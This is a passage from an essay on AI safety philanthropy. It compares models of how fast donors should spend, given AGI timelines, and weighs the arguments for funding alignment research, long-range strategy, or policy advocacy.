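Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate how much of their money donors should spend each year. They treat all donors as one funder with about $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% later. The funder can buy research or influence, which includes new laws and good relationships with AI companies. With their best guesses, the equation for research is

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03 · R

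where R is the stock of useful research and x is yearly spending. Doubling the spending produces new research only 23% faster, and 3% of the stock becomes obsolete each year. Returns on influence diminish faster, and half of it disappears in under three years. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the best chance of success, given when AGI might arrive.

The table shows what share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Some entries are ranges because Cook and Corlouer report slightly different figures in different places.

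| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected in 2030 | In 2040 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that donors were actually spending at most 3% a year. Shorter timelines raise the best spending rate at every level of difficulty, especially when the problem is hard. A likely reason is that a funder with plenty of time can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve, while one with little time gains nothing by waiting. In every case, the money divides about equally between research and influence. That split depends on assuming that neither can fully replace the other. If they were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money would go to research.

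The exact percentages deserve little trust. Cook says he thought about each of the model's roughly 40 inputs for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth in the model belonged to Bankman-Fried, whose exchange went bankrupt the following month. The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for. One reader with experience of such models thought the approach was broadly right but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable.

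A simpler calculation points in the same direction. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, wanted to give away equal amounts each year until AI made his money irrelevant. If he thought that was equally likely to happen in five years or ten, he would give 15% of his starting wealth each year for five years and then 5% a year. With a median timeline of seven years, he should start at about 20%. His earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never recommended more than 5% a year, even with short timelines. Both models favour faster spending when time is short, but the rates they recommend differ widely.

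MacAskill thinks the largest donors should mostly wait. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Davidson discuss investments that might grow 10- to 100-fold before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Donors could then buy AI labour, so they would no longer be limited by how many people they can hire. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors give about 5% of their money before the end of 2029. It argues that they should give 30% to 50% by then.

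Part of the case against waiting resembles Kaufman's argument for giving before the wave of new donations, because future donors already hold AI shares and their money will grow too. Suppose a donor can either add $1 billion to the $1 billion others are giving now, or wait and add $10 billion to $1 trillion. If returns are logarithmic, the first gift adds 0.69 units of value and the second adds 0.01. Cheaper AI labour doesn't change this comparison, because it increases what every donor's money can buy by the same factor. Waiting would be better only if it gave donors much better opportunities than they have now, or let them act while other donors were still slow to adapt.

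MacAskill and Davidson also recognise that money spent now can build the organisations that later donors will need. MacAskill worries that learning to give well on a large scale may take years of practice that AI can't shorten, and he thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

### The case for technical research first

Many people who expect superintelligence think that nearly everything depends on alignment. They expect humanity to lose control permanently if alignment fails, and to be able to ask aligned AI to solve its other problems if alignment succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who reject this view, cite earlier essays by Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, for the idea that the outcome is close to all or nothing. Aschenbrenner also put technical research first when he called for billion-dollar alignment projects.

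The best objection is MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that some decisions will come before aligned superintelligence can help. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Better technology would not have made him or his advisers think ten times faster. The objection shows that some preparation can't wait, but not that preparation should get more money than alignment.

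### The case for strategy and preparation first

MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought want more work on dangers other than misalignment, such as a small group using AI to seize power. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates two ways to improve the future, which can be written as

expected value = p · v

Here p is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and v is how good the future would be in that case, as a share of the best possible future. If p is 80% and v is 30%, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.3 points of value, while raising v by one point adds 0.8. If p were 30% and v 80%, the figures would be reversed. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely but expects a mediocre future should therefore favour preparation, as long as v is about as easy to raise as p.

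That condition is the weak point, because researchers have little idea how to measure v, and a plan for sharing power or governing space achieves nothing if AI takes over first. Forethought itself thinks this kind of work has the most influence if AI research is fully automated more than ten years from now, and that work to prevent takeover has the most influence if automation comes in two to ten years. These rough judgements leave out how likely each date is, but they suggest that a donor confident of short timelines should give less to long-range preparation.

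### The case for advocacy first

A safety method protects people only if companies use it. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) argues that competition will discourage companies from adopting costly methods until the law requires them to. It reports that the AI industry spent over $100 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, while the largest advocacy group for AI safety spent $310,000. Dickens also put policy first in *Where I am donating in 2024*, because he thought alignment research might well fail to solve the problem in time.

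Timing strengthens the argument. *We need unhobbled donors*, written before the November 2026 midterm elections, warned that money arriving in 2028 could not buy the same political influence, because politicians were already forming their positions on AI.

The gap in spending shows that advocacy is neglected, but it doesn't show that more donations would change laws. Lobbying is hard to observe, so donors can't easily tell which groups do it well. The size of the gap is also in dispute. *Stop donating to AI safety research* counted only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but a reader named five more worth over $1 million each. The writer replied that these had gone to charities, not lobbying groups.

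US tax law also favors donations to research charities over donations to lobbying groups. By the writer's calculation, giving $1 million to a research charity costs an American who earns $5 million a year only about $659,000 after federal tax. For the same cost, the donor could give a lobbying group only $659,000, so each dollar given there has to do about one and a half times as much good. A donor who thinks it does should still find out whether the group has a realistic law to campaign for. Flynn worried in 2017 that a badly chosen law could be hard to reverse.

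### Why people should not simply follow the money

Money can move from one kind of work to another much more easily than people can. Suppose a unit of strategic progress is three times as valuable as a unit of technical progress, and an engineer could produce either ten technical units or two strategic units in a year. The engineer would do more good in technical work, by ten to six. The field's present split, about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, strategy and advocacy, is little help in deciding where that engineer should work.

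The best timeline to plan for can also differ between people and money. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on the possibility that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. Funders may have more influence if this happens around 2035, because new organisations would have time to grow and spend the funding.

Sometimes a suitable person can't work in a neglected area until somebody pays for a job there. A UK lobbyist with five or six years' experience said in a comment on *Stop donating to AI safety research* that they had found only one or two suitable AI safety vacancies in six to twelve months of looking. A grant to an organisation that wanted to hire a lobbyist might help this person, but telling more people to enter advocacy wouldn't.

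In other cases, a field can't use more money well until it has the right person. Suppose that in the $300 million example, one good research manager would let strategic work use $75 million well instead of $50 million. Moving the extra $25 million from technical to strategic work would then do as much good as adding about $26 million to the technical budget. Someone who could do that job might contribute far more by taking it than by becoming another researcher in either field.
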